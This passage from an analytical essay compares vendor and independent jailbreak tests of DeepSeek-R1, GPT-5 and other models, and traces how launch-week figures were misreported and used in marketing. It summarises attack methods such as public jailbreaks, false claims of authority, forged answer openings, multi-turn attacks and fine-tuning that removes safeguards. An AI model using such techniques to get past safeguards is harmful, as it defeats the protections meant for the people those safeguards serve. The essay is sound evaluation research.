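GPT-4o's security score is also odd because it rose from 33.78 in the Grok 4 report of 14 July to 81.95 by 8 August, both without a system prompt. CyberScoop also reported the July figure. The safety score barely moved, from 18.04 to 20.06. OpenAI might have updated GPT-4o, or SPLX might have changed its tests or made an error, but SPLX didn't mention the change. The change matters because the comparison with GPT-4o was one of the main findings of the GPT-5 report. GPT-5 trailed GPT-4o by 80 points on this measure using the August figure, but would have trailed by about 32 using the July one.

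It is also doubtful that the basic prompt was OpenAI's, although SPLX implied it was by referring to "OpenAI's internal prompt layer". The methods section of the same post describes the basic prompt as minimal and generic. SPLX's *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025), published three days later, says the firm based the basic prompt on instructions that software companies in finance usually give. If SPLX used the same kind of prompt for GPT-5, the scores don't show how ChatGPT would have done with OpenAI's own instructions.

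### The hardened prompt that lowered the score

Prompt hardening lowered GPT-5's overall score from 57 to 55 in the table, although SPLX claimed that its hardening brings the model to "enterprise-grade safety levels". Security and business alignment improved, but safety fell from 57.15 to 51.57, and safety seems to make up most of the overall score.

A two-point fall could be noise, and a customer who cares mainly about keeping a chatbot on topic might accept the trade-off. The claim of enterprise-grade safety is much harder to defend. In SPLX's manual, the "low risk" band starts at 80. Three weeks before the GPT-5 report, SPLX had judged Kimi K2 not ready for safe deployment even with a hardened prompt. Its scores with that prompt were 59.52 for security, 82.70 for safety and 86.39 for business alignment, all higher than GPT-5's.

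Hardening has worked far better on other models. It raised GLM-4.5's security score from 54.11 with a basic prompt to 95.48, and GPT-4o's from 52.37 to 94.40. One possible reason is that SPLX's tool rewrites a prompt in response to successful attacks and then retests the model, so the final score partly measures how well the new prompt handles attacks it was written to stop. A fairer test would use attacks the tool hadn't seen. GPT-5 had been out for only a day, which may have left little time for rewriting, though SPLX didn't offer that explanation.

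### Where the 89 percent came from

Information Security Buzz wrote on 12 August that GPT-5 without a system prompt "will fall for a whopping 89% of attacks". This is the figure most often quoted from SPLX's report, but SPLX had published no such rate. The 89 is 100 minus the report's overall score of 11, and the article's other attack rates come from the same subtraction: 43% from a score of 57, 71% from 29, 19% from 81 and 3% from 97.

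Subtracting the score from 100 would give the share of successful attacks only if every test counted equally. Suppose a suite has 50 minor tests worth one point each and 50 serious tests worth nine points each. A model that passes every minor test and fails every serious one earns 50 of the 500 points, or 10 out of 100. Subtraction would give a failure rate of 90%, even though the model failed only half the tests. The share of attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 could be higher or lower than 89%, and SPLX's post doesn't contain the data to work it out.

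The figure changed further as other sites repeated it. iHLS's *Security Testing Reveals Major Vulnerabilities in GPT-5’s Default Configuration* described GPT-5 as vulnerable to 89% of more than 1,000 prompts. Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* called the figure a "jailbreak success rate", although jailbreaks were only one part of one of SPLX's categories. A United Nations University page repeated the 89% and described the basic prompt as the standard ChatGPT safety setting.

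CyberInsider and SecurityWeek avoided the mistake. CyberInsider correctly called the 11 a score on SPLX's composite metric, and SecurityWeek covered the report without citing the 89%. SPLX is partly to blame for the confusion, because it had printed its scores for other models with percentage signs and, in the Grok 4 report, called a business alignment score of 98.2 a "98% pass-rate". A journalist who had read that could reasonably assume that a score of 11 meant an 11% pass rate.

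### Four rates for "DeepSeek-R1"

Between 31 January and 11 February 2025, vendors published four rates for what most readers would have taken to be the same model.

| Vendor | Rate | Model tested | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 100% | R1 | Goals reached at least once |
| AppSOC | 91% | Probably the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen version | Failed jailbreak tests |
| Qualys | 58% | The 8-billion-parameter Llama version | Individual attacks that succeeded |
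| Enkrypt AI | 45% | R1, according to the report | Successful harmful-content tests |

All four figures could be correct, because the vendors probably tested three different models between them and counted different things. Cisco's and Qualys's figures could differ widely even if they had tested the same model. Qualys ran 885 attacks using 18 jailbreaks, or about 49 attacks per jailbreak, so it may have tried the same 49 or so requests with each one. Under Cisco's rule, a request would count as a success if any of the 18 jailbreaks worked. Since 58% of the attacks succeeded, nearly every request might have succeeded at least once, and Qualys could have reported a rate close to 100%.

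Only Cisco and Enkrypt appear to have tested R1 itself, and the gap between their results is also easy to explain. Cisco's requests were all plainly harmful, and a single success was enough to count a request as successful. Enkrypt used its own questions, some fairly harmless, and reported the share of tests that succeeded but not how many attempts each test allowed.

Enkrypt's and Cisco's results mostly agree where they can be compared. Both companies tested R1, GPT-4o, a Claude model and a version of o1, and both found R1 the easiest to attack, followed by GPT-4o, then Claude, then o1. They used different versions of Claude and o1, and Cisco's later rate for o1-preview, 56%, would have made it easier to attack than Claude. But both found R1 weaker than GPT-4o using different questions and attacks, which is better evidence than either company's percentage alone. The size of the gap is less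 certain, because R1's failure rate was 2.5 times GPT-4o's in Enkrypt's tests and less than 1.2 times in Cisco's. GPT-4o failed on 86% of the goals in Cisco's tests, which left little room for a higher rate.

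## What slower and more independent tests found

Later tests confirmed that DeepSeek-R1 was easy to jailbreak, but their results vary widely on how much worse it was than its rivals. SPLX's claim that GPT-5 was far less safe than GPT-4o has weaker support. The later testers include a US government body, university researchers, a nonprofit and the models' developers. Most did not sell filters, though several had other reasons to prefer one result.

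### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce's NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with three OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST calls R1-0528 the most secure DeepSeek model, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

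Cisco's program searched for a jailbreak that worked on each goal, so its results didn't show whether only a persistent attacker could jailbreak R1. CAISI's test addressed that question by using a jailbreak that was already in circulation, which an attacker could use without a search program.

NIST's summary doesn't give the number of requests or say who judged the answers. Drawing on the full report, Ticong (2025) writes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models. Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models itself instead of using the vendors' services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, because outsiders can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4.

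CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, describes a later version of the test more fully. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious purpose. For each model, they used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. Other models graded the answers for compliance, and the testers measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. The 2025 test can't have been identical, because its 94% result isn't possible with 30 requests (28 successes would give 93%, and 29 would give 97%).

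In the 2026 test, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filter, but tested the closed US models through cloud services with their usual safeguards on. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. If the 2025 test was set up the same way, the filters on the US services may account for part of the gap between its 94% and 8% results.

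The evaluation had a clear political context. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". He also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's report was more careful. It warned that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The report also said that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other.

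Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused NIST of a "trick" and distinguished the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China from the risk of running the model on one's own computer. The distinction is important for privacy, but it doesn't weaken the jailbreak result, because CAISI tested copies of the models that it ran itself.

CAISI's later work is some evidence that it doesn't simply produce the answers its minister would like. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost less to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later it found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak.

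### Early tests by a nonprofit and by academics

FAR.AI published its first results on R1 on 3 February 2025, three days after Cisco. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tried about a dozen jailbreaks on R1, its 70-billion-parameter distilled version, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether the model refused and how specific and convincing any harmful answer was.

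One test found that R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" than the other models, and that the differences varied a lot from one jailbreak to the next. R1 did especially badly on requests about non-violent crimes such as fraud and hacking. "Somewhat less robust" is much milder than Cisco's "contrasts starkly", even though two of the comparison models were the same in both tests.

In their main experiment, they tested a different kind of attack by training four of the models, including the distilled R1, on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak. Before this training, the models had refused nearly all the plain requests. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% for harmfulness and rarely refused. Murphy and colleagues argue that anyone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards, whichever company made it. If they are right, resistance to jailbreaks offers little protection against an attacker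 with the skill and money to retrain a downloaded model. FAR.AI doesn't sell a filter, but it argues for more research on safeguards, and evidence that they are fragile helps its case.

A larger academic study, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed later in February. It tested R1 on several public benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Two of the eight researchers worked at Cisco, which partly funded the study, so it isn't fully independent of the best-known launch-week report, which was Cisco's. Its results nevertheless fit poorly with Cisco's account.

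| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Prompt injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.6% | 61.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.1% | 47.1% | 25.1% |
| R1, distilled 70B version | 74.6% | 54.0% | 39.0% |
| R1 | 73.9% | 48.4% | 40.2% |
| o3-mini | 56.6% | 29.9% | 15.5% |

R1 was the hardest of the four open models to jailbreak. The jailbreak test had 810 prompts, so the eight-point gap between R1 and Llama is unlikely to be due to chance. But R1 was the easiest of the four to attack with prompt injection. It also did worst on 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, giving a safe answer 7.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

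The plain requests came from AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts based on company policies and government regulations. R1 answered nearly half of them unsafely, while the models in FAR.AI's main experiment had refused almost everything before retraining. The different sets of prompts probably explain much of this gap, since even o3-mini, the safest model in the table, failed 30% of AIR-Bench.

The jailbreak figures come from a dataset that contains harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so some of the "successes" may be ordinary answers. The paper is also inconsistent about R1. Its main jailbreak table gives a success rate of 73.9%, but another table reports that 33.2% of R1's final answers in the same test were safe, which implies a rate of 66.8%.

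In that second table, Zhou and colleagues judged R1's written reasoning separately from its answers and rated only 18.9% of the reasoning safe. A judge that read the reasoning would have reported an attack success rate of 81.1%, about 14 points higher than a judge that read only the answers. Cisco never said whether its judge read the reasoning.

Success rates also don't measure how useful a harmful answer is. When R1 and V3 both answered a harmful request, R1's answer tended to be more detailed and helpful. In simulated phishing conversations, an automated grader scored R1's skill at manipulation at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on small models from Google and Meta.

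### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 includes a long safety section. Some of its figures date from April 2025, well after the vendors' reports. The paper's unflattering results are especially credible because a developer would like its own model to look safe.

R1's worst result was on HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco had used. Without any outside filter, R1 scored 35.0% for safety, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o1. DeepSeek covers jailbreaks separately, so these prompts apparently didn't use them.

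DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to copyright failures, such as supplying song lyrics on request. But copyright can't explain all the failures if DeepSeek used all 400 text requests in HarmBench, 100 of which concerned copyright. A score of 35.0% would then mean that R1 failed 260 requests. Even if it failed every copyright request, it would have failed at least 160 of the other 300, or 53%.

R1's visible reasoning accounts for more of the gap. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning, the score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%, closing 23 of the 38 points between R1 and GPT-4o. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found about unsafe reasoning.

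DeepSeek also used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the classifier that comes with HarmBench, which it found unreliable. The Cisco and Pennsylvania researchers had used that classifier, with modified instructions, in the follow-up to their R1 test.

DeepSeek's own test gave a milder result. Its staff wrote 560 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. GPT-4o again rated the answers, and its ratings matched human ratings on more than 95% of a sample. R1 answered unsafely 25.2% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (22.0%) and far more often than o1 (9.0%).

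### Bare models and finished products

All the R1 figures so far from DeepSeek's tests are for the bare model, the version people can download. DeepSeek's official service adds what the company calls a risk control system. It checks the user's messages against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which reviews them against written safety rules. The service can then withdraw the answer.

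| DeepSeek's tests | R1 alone | R1 with risk control | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench safety score | 35.0% | 89.3% | 72.7% | 84.0% |
| Unsafe answers, in-house questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 9.0% |
| Rejections, in-house questions | 5.6% | 27.3% | 17.1% | 50.4% |

With its filter, R1 looks slightly safer than o1 on both tests. DeepSeek says the results for other companies' models already include whatever outside controls those companies use, so it considers the filtered R1 the proper comparison. But R1 rejected nearly five times as many questions with the filter on. DeepSeek also counted automatic refusals on HarmBench as safe, whether or not the filter was right to block the answer.

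The first column is more relevant to a company planning to run R1 on its own servers without adding a filter, and the second to someone using DeepSeek's app. Neither column helps much in judging whether DeepSeek or OpenAI trained the safer model, because the OpenAI results may reflect filters that outsiders can't remove. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their comparison with o3-mini.

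### Which verdicts on R1 held up

Cisco and Enkrypt AI had both reported that R1 was easier to attack than OpenAI's o1. Most later tests that compared R1 without a filter to an OpenAI reasoning model also found R1 less safe. One exception is Do-Not-Answer, one of six public benchmarks in DeepSeek's paper, on which R1's safety score was 94.8% and o1's was 86.2%. R1 scored below o1 on the other five, although the gap was large only on HarmBench. The evidence therefore supports the vendors' ranking fairly well, but the size of the gap is less certain.

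| Test | R1's failure rate | Comparator's failure rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI, harmful content | 45% | o1, about 4% | 11 |
| CAISI, common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | US reference models, 8% | 12 |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench | 65% | o1, 16% | 4 |
| DeepSeek, in-house questions | 25.2% | o1, 9.0% | 2.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, jailbreaks | 73.9% | o3-mini, 56.6% | 1.3 |

Enkrypt's figure of 11 times is close to CAISI's result, but the tests and comparison models were so different that the match is probably a coincidence. Knowing only that R1 was "11 times" worse would badly mislead a reader about how it did in three of the five tests.

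Cisco's 100% figure also has only partial support. CAISI's 94% is close, but it concerns a later version of R1. Zhou and colleagues found a much lower rate, 74%, probably because they used ready-made prompts, while Cisco's program kept adapting its attacks and needed only one success per goal.

Cisco's suggestion that R1 stood apart from the other leading models is the weakest part of its verdict. Llama nearly tied with R1 in Cisco's own test, and a newer Llama model did worse than R1 in the academic jailbreak test. The evidence on GPT-4o is mixed, since R1 trailed it by 38 points on HarmBench but by only 3 on DeepSeek's in-house questions.

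None of these later tests covers the small distilled models that Qualys and, probably, AppSOC attacked, so the rates those firms published remain unconfirmed. Tests of the 70-billion-parameter version hint at what distillation does. That model gave more unsafe answers to plain requests than the Llama model it came from, but it resisted jailbreaks better. Zhou and colleagues wrote that distillation had reduced safety in all their tests, but their own jailbreak figures contradict this.

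Cisco's explanation, that cheap training methods had damaged R1's safeguards, is still unproven. DeepSeek's figures show that R1 answered plain harmful requests more readily than V3, with an unsafe rate of 25.2% on the in-house questions against V3's 17.6%, but V3 was the weaker of the two in the academic jailbreak test. Zhou and colleagues thought R1 had probably received too little safety training. That explanation is simpler and fits the results at least as well, including the RealSafe-R1 experiment, in which extra safety training made distilled versions of R1 refuse more.

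### Was GPT-5 less safe than GPT-4o?

SPLX concluded that GPT-4o was safer than GPT-5, with or without a system prompt. But according to CyberScoop, Microsoft executive Sarah Bird said the company's own testers had rated GPT-5 among the safest models OpenAI had made. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells access to GPT-5. It said the attacks it tried included malware and fraud, but its statements in the article give no success rates.

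SPLX co-founder Ante Gojsalic told CyberScoop that GPT-5's performance was "terrible". He suggested that developers compete on abilities such as coding and give security less weight, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "probably" chosen tests with little relevance to industry. OpenAI answered that it had used StrongReject, the academic benchmark that FAR.AI had also used on R1.

For both generations, OpenAI's system card gives the share of answers that were not unsafe. The table below converts these shares to failure rates.

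| Type of request, with a known jailbreak | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.3% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 4.5% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The fast model, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse than GPT-4o in three of the four categories, which OpenAI called close to parity. OpenAI also disclosed statistically significant declines on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although it judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. The model improved on requests for illicit help. OpenAI said the model had become worse at putting system instructions ahead of a user's messages, which is the kind of weakness SPLX tests for.

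OpenAI's own figures give SPLX's claim some support, but only for the fast model. In every category, GPT-4o failed at least seven times as often as the reasoning model. SPLX also reported far larger gaps between GPT-5 and GPT-4o than OpenAI did. With a basic system prompt, for example, SPLX gave GPT-5 a safety score of 57 and GPT-4o a score of 95.

OpenAI's test has its own weaknesses. The company used known jailbreaks, which it could have trained its models to resist, and its own models graded the answers. A model that rarely fails on familiar attacks may fail much more often on new ones. SPLX also tested things that OpenAI's jailbreak table doesn't measure, such as whether a chatbot would promote a competitor.

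None of the independent evaluations discussed here ran the same attacks on both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which could settle much of this. CAISI evaluated GPT-5 without GPT-4o, and FAR.AI tested GPT-4o six months before GPT-5 existed. CAISI's result is still relevant because, if GPT-5 was one of the reference models that averaged 8% under a common jailbreak, at least one version of it resisted public attacks reasonably well. Gojsalic's explanation about commercial priorities may be right, but comparing scores can't test it.

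NeuralTrust and Tenable had made the much narrower claim that they could jailbreak GPT-5, and nothing in the later results conflicts with it.

### Newer models and longer conversations

By 2026, plain requests had become almost useless for telling whether a DeepSeek model was safe. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that the model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three different jailbreaks then succeeded almost every time:

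| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for an earlier model | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of authority | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A forged start to the model's answer | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first attack had circulated on social media when DeepSeek-V3.2 was current, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers could have been useful to a criminal. FAR.AI's post didn't compare V4-Pro with another model, but the UK AI Security Institute's team had needed more than seven hours to break the stronger of the two models that Davies described.

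FAR.AI attacked the newer model through DeepSeek's official API, not a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek's risk control system either didn't cover the API or failed to stop the attacks. Either way, the large improvement DeepSeek reported for its filtered service in 2025 didn't protect the newer model from these attacks.

CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro, published ten days before FAR.AI's, covers only capability and cost. But CAISI included DeepSeek V4 for comparison in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. It judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it had tested.

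Cisco's later research raises doubts about the method behind its R1 report. In May 2026, Cisco published results for 15 closed models from five American companies. It tested each model with 2,006 single messages and about 466 attacks within longer conversations. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of the single messages succeeded, compared with 24.68% of the conversational attacks. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 2.19% and 11.16%. Cisco warned against relying on single-message rates, which were the only kind in its R1 report.

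Longer conversations may not explain the whole difference. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the attack success rate fell instead, from about 64% for single messages to 29% in conversations. An attacker with several messages can always open with the best single one, so extra messages shouldn't lower the success rate on the same goals. The two sets of tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in how hard their goals are or how they count attempts.

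The conversational rates are also less precise than they look. Cisco calculated its margins of error as if every attack were independent, but the 466 or so attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations. For GPT-5.4, the margin is about 4 percentage points if the attacks were independent, and nearly 9 if all the attacks in a conversation tended to succeed or fail together. The gap between 2.74% and 24.68% is clear even with the wider margin.

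Cisco sells testing, and it recommends that companies do more of it before each release. But it acknowledged the study's limits. The researchers reused success labels from an existing Cisco dataset without judging the answers again, and they tested base models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product.

A result for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast is relevant to Cisco's old theory about R1. Turning on the model's reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%, and that of single-message attacks from 34.15% to 23.98%. The comparison can't show what reasoning training did to R1, but it is further evidence that a reasoning model isn't necessarily easier to jailbreak.

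## Evidence of marketing and of the news cycle's influence

Critics who call launch-week reports marketing may mean that the vendors had a commercial motive, that news coverage determined which models they tested and when, or that these pressures distorted the findings. The evidence of a commercial motive is overwhelming, and the evidence that vendors followed the news is good. Distortion is easy to find in press releases and news stories but much harder to show in the tests themselves.

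### What the vendors were selling

The table covers five of the seven main reports, plus one on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by Holistic AI, a London firm that tests AI models. The news peak is 27 January for R1, the day US technology shares fell, and launch day for the other two models.

| Report | Days since release | Days since peak of news | Own product named | Remedy recommended | Sales offer |
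|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco on R1 | 11 | 4 | AI Defense | Third-party guardrails | None in the post |
| Enkrypt AI on R1 | 11 | 4 | Sentry Red Teaming | Guardrails and monitoring | Contact details |
| Qualys on a distilled R1 | 11 | 4 | TotalAI | Guardrails, TotalAI | Demo and 30-day trial |
| NeuralTrust on GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | None in the post | Red teaming and an "AI gateway" | Demo |
| SPLX on GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | Probe, Prompt Hardening, Guardrails | Prompt hardening and guardrails | Free red-team scan |
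| Holistic AI on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 4 | Governance Platform | Continuous audits | Demo |

AppSOC published its R1 report 15 days after the peak, and Tenable its GPT-5 report after four.

Every firm in the table recommended something it sold, but only SPLX published a test of its own remedy. In that test, GPT-5 scored slightly lower overall with SPLX's hardened prompt than with a basic one. SPLX also called a protection layer like its other product, Guardrails, "indispensable", but gave no score for GPT-5 with Guardrails running. The launch-week reports contain almost no evidence to support the advice to buy a filter, but the advice may still be sound, since Microsoft's filters stopped most of the jailbreaks in AppSOC's test of R1 on Azure.

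The motive is clearest at Cisco because the company discussed it with investors. Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense on 15 January, five days before DeepSeek released R1 and 16 days before Cisco published its report on the model. The product wasn't due to go on general sale until March, which may be why the report offers no trial. On 12 February, in the prepared remarks for Cisco's *Q2FY25 Earnings Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Chuck Robbins told investors that AI security was "top-of-mind" for customers, "especially in light of the emergence of new AI models". He listed the resulting demand for security among the "tailwinds for Cisco".

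An analyst then asked about competition, including DeepSeek. In the transcript of Cisco's answers, Robbins brings up the 50-prompt test, saying "I think we ran our AI defense model" and that this was "in 48 hours of this thing being out". But Cisco wrote in its post that a research team had used a method "similar to" the one in AI Defense, and that a week of headlines had prompted the test. A test within 48 hours of R1's release would have come several days before the market fall. Robbins was speaking off the cuff and may have meant 48 hours from some later point. Still, within two weeks of the research's publication, Cisco's chief executive was using it to promote a product to investors.

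Some readers suspected a different motive, and one commenter on Cisco's post accused the company of "pandering to big players and undermining a disruptor". The evidence for this is weak. Robbins told the same analyst that wider access to AI models would help businesses adopt AI faster, which would be good for a company that sells network equipment. A security company also benefits when customers use AI and worry about it, whichever country the model comes from. Cisco's 2026 study of closed models found that every model it tested from the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI was vulnerable in longer conversations, with attack success rates of at least 7.89%.

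### How the news affected what vendors tested

Cisco's post gives the most direct evidence of the news cycle's influence. After noting the coverage of R1, Cisco wrote that the model's security had received little discussion and that this was "why we decided" to test it. The timing of the other reports fits this explanation. Enkrypt AI and Qualys published on the same day as Cisco, and Computer Weekly described a "legion" of technology and security experts who had spent the preceding days studying DeepSeek's rise.

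The news may have influenced which results vendors promoted more than which models they tested. Enkrypt AI compared R1's toxicity with results for more than 100 other models on its own leaderboard, so it had clearly been testing models that were not major news.

GPT-5's release was itself the news, so it is unclear from the dates whether vendors were responding to the release or to the news coverage. By then several firms were routinely testing new models. Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* has entries for Grok-3 on 25 February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 28 February and GPT-4.5 on 14 March. Holistic AI was following the developers' release calendar, and none of those launches had caused a stock-market panic.

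### Enkrypt AI's report and its press release

Enkrypt AI published both a full report on R1 and a press release about it, so readers can see what changed between them. The press release, by Enkrypt AI (2025), begins with the fall in share prices and a remark by the investor Marc Andreessen that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". It ends with a quotation from the chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, about an "AI arms race" and people with "biochemical warfare ambitions". None of this is in Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report on LLM DeepSeek R1* (2025), which is drier. Several findings also became stronger or less precise:

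| Subject | Full report | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.5 times "more vulnerable to generating insecure code" than o1 | 4.5 times more likely than o1 to generate "functional hacking tools" |
| Toxicity | Bottom 20% of a leaderboard "for producing toxic content" | Bottom 20% "for AI safety" |
| Chemical and biological knowledge | 13% of attacks succeeded, 3.5 times o1's rate | 3.5 times o1's rate, with no percentage |
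| Remedies | More safety training, regular testing, guardrails, monitoring and risk reports | Guardrails and continuous monitoring |

The most serious change is from "insecure code" to "functional hacking tools". Enkrypt's tests included requests for malware, so the release could fairly mention malicious code. But "functional" means the code works, and the report doesn't mention anyone running it. The report prints only one program, which was written for DOS.

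The toxicity ranking covered only one of Enkrypt's five kinds of test, the one for insults, threats, profanity and sexual content. R1 failed that test less often than any of the others. A reader of the press release would think Enkrypt had ranked R1 near the bottom for overall safety.

Enkrypt's report on R1 first recommended training the model further on examples from red-team tests. A company running its own copy of R1 could do this, perhaps without buying a filter. The press release omitted this recommendation but kept the ones for guardrails and monitoring. Enkrypt's own platform monitors for threats and removes them. Press releases are short and have to omit some things, and this one did keep the report's concession that R1 might suit narrow uses. But most of the changes from the report made R1 sound more dangerous or Enkrypt's product sound more necessary.

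### From press release to headline

The phrases "functional hacking tools" and "for AI safety" appear in the press release but not in the full report, so they help trace where journalists got their information.

The Manila Times' *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (2025) carried the release's findings word for word on the day Enkrypt issued it. BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds* reproduced the release's bullet points and called them a study. IT-Online repeated the claim about R1's ranking for AI safety. Computer Weekly repeated the claim about hacking tools but was more careful elsewhere, calling the evidence preliminary, putting "persuasive" in quotation marks when describing the terrorist recruitment blog, and noting that scientists had known for years how mustard gas affects DNA.

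Journalists introduced other errors. Enkrypt had reported that 45% of its harmful-content tests succeeded. TechRadar reported this as "Nearly half of the tests conducted (45%)", although Enkrypt had published no overall rate. TechRadar also wrote that R1 was 11 times more likely "to be exploited by cybercriminals". Enkrypt's figure was for producing harmful content in a test, and Enkrypt had no data on what criminals were doing.

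In Fortune's coverage of Cisco's report, Dyos compared R1's 100% rate only with o1-preview's 26%, omitting the much higher rates that Cisco had published for Llama and GPT-4o. A reader commenting under Cisco's post pointed out that those two models "don't fare much better".

HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* assured readers that AppSOC wasn't sounding alarms "willy-nilly" and had put R1 through "rigorous testing", but AppSOC had probably tested the smallest distilled model.

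United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering* was among the articles that turned SPLX's overall scores for GPT-5 into failure rates by subtracting them from 100. It also reported that GPT-5 had failed 43% of the business alignment tests, but 43 was the model's score in that category, so the same subtraction would have given 57%. Based partly on these figures, the article argued that more sophisticated models may be easier to manipulate.

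### What governments and international bodies did with the reports

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of news reports about AI "incidents" and "hazards", which includes NeuralTrust's Molotov cocktail demonstration. *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak*, the OECD's entry, classifies the demonstration as an incident on the grounds that the AI system "has directly led to harm", and lists physical injury among the types of harm.

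Nobody was injured. A tester obtained the instructions, and NeuralTrust removed the details before publishing. The entry describes only a possible harm to people or property "if the instructions are acted upon". The page labels the explanation as AI-written and includes a disclaimer that its contents should not be treated as the OECD's official view. Even so, a researcher who counts incidents in the database without reading them would count a vendor's test as a case of real harm.

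The influence on legislators is harder to find. In April 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its executive summary lists four findings, which are that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, manipulates answers to suit the CCP, probably copied American models, and appears to use restricted American chips. The summary includes no jailbreak rates. The committee's main recommendation, tighter export controls, would make sense even if R1 had resisted every jailbreak.

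The reports also had little to do with at least one early ban. *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2025), linked bans by NASA, the US Navy and the Australian government to the danger of users coaxing unsafe content out of models. But according to TechRadar, CNBC reported NASA's block on 31 January, the same day Cisco, Enkrypt and Qualys published their reports, so NASA could hardly have been reacting to them. TechRadar attributed the wave of bans and investigations to concerns about privacy as well as security. Privacy is the more likely reason for a government agency to act, since an agency has more to fear from employees sending documents to China than asking a chatbot how to make weapons.

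The US government later ran its own jailbreak tests in the CAISI evaluation of September 2025, so it didn't have to rely on the vendors' figures.

### How accurate reports can give a false picture

Even if every vendor report were accurate, the reports as a group could mislead, because vendors choose what to test and which results to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay studied this problem in an older part of the security industry in *A tale of two cybers* (2020). They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from security companies and 71 from independent research centres.

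The researchers argue that a free public report works mainly as an advertisement for paid services. Customers can't easily measure how good a security company is, so the company shows its skill by analysing an impressive attack. This favours reports on unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble paying customers. Charities, activists and journalists can rarely afford expensive protection, so the researchers expected companies to neglect attacks on them.

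The results fit the theory. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to such groups, and 22 were mainly about them. Of the 40 cases in which commercial reports attributed these attacks to a government, 35 involved China, Russia or Iran, compared with 6 of 17 in the independent reports.

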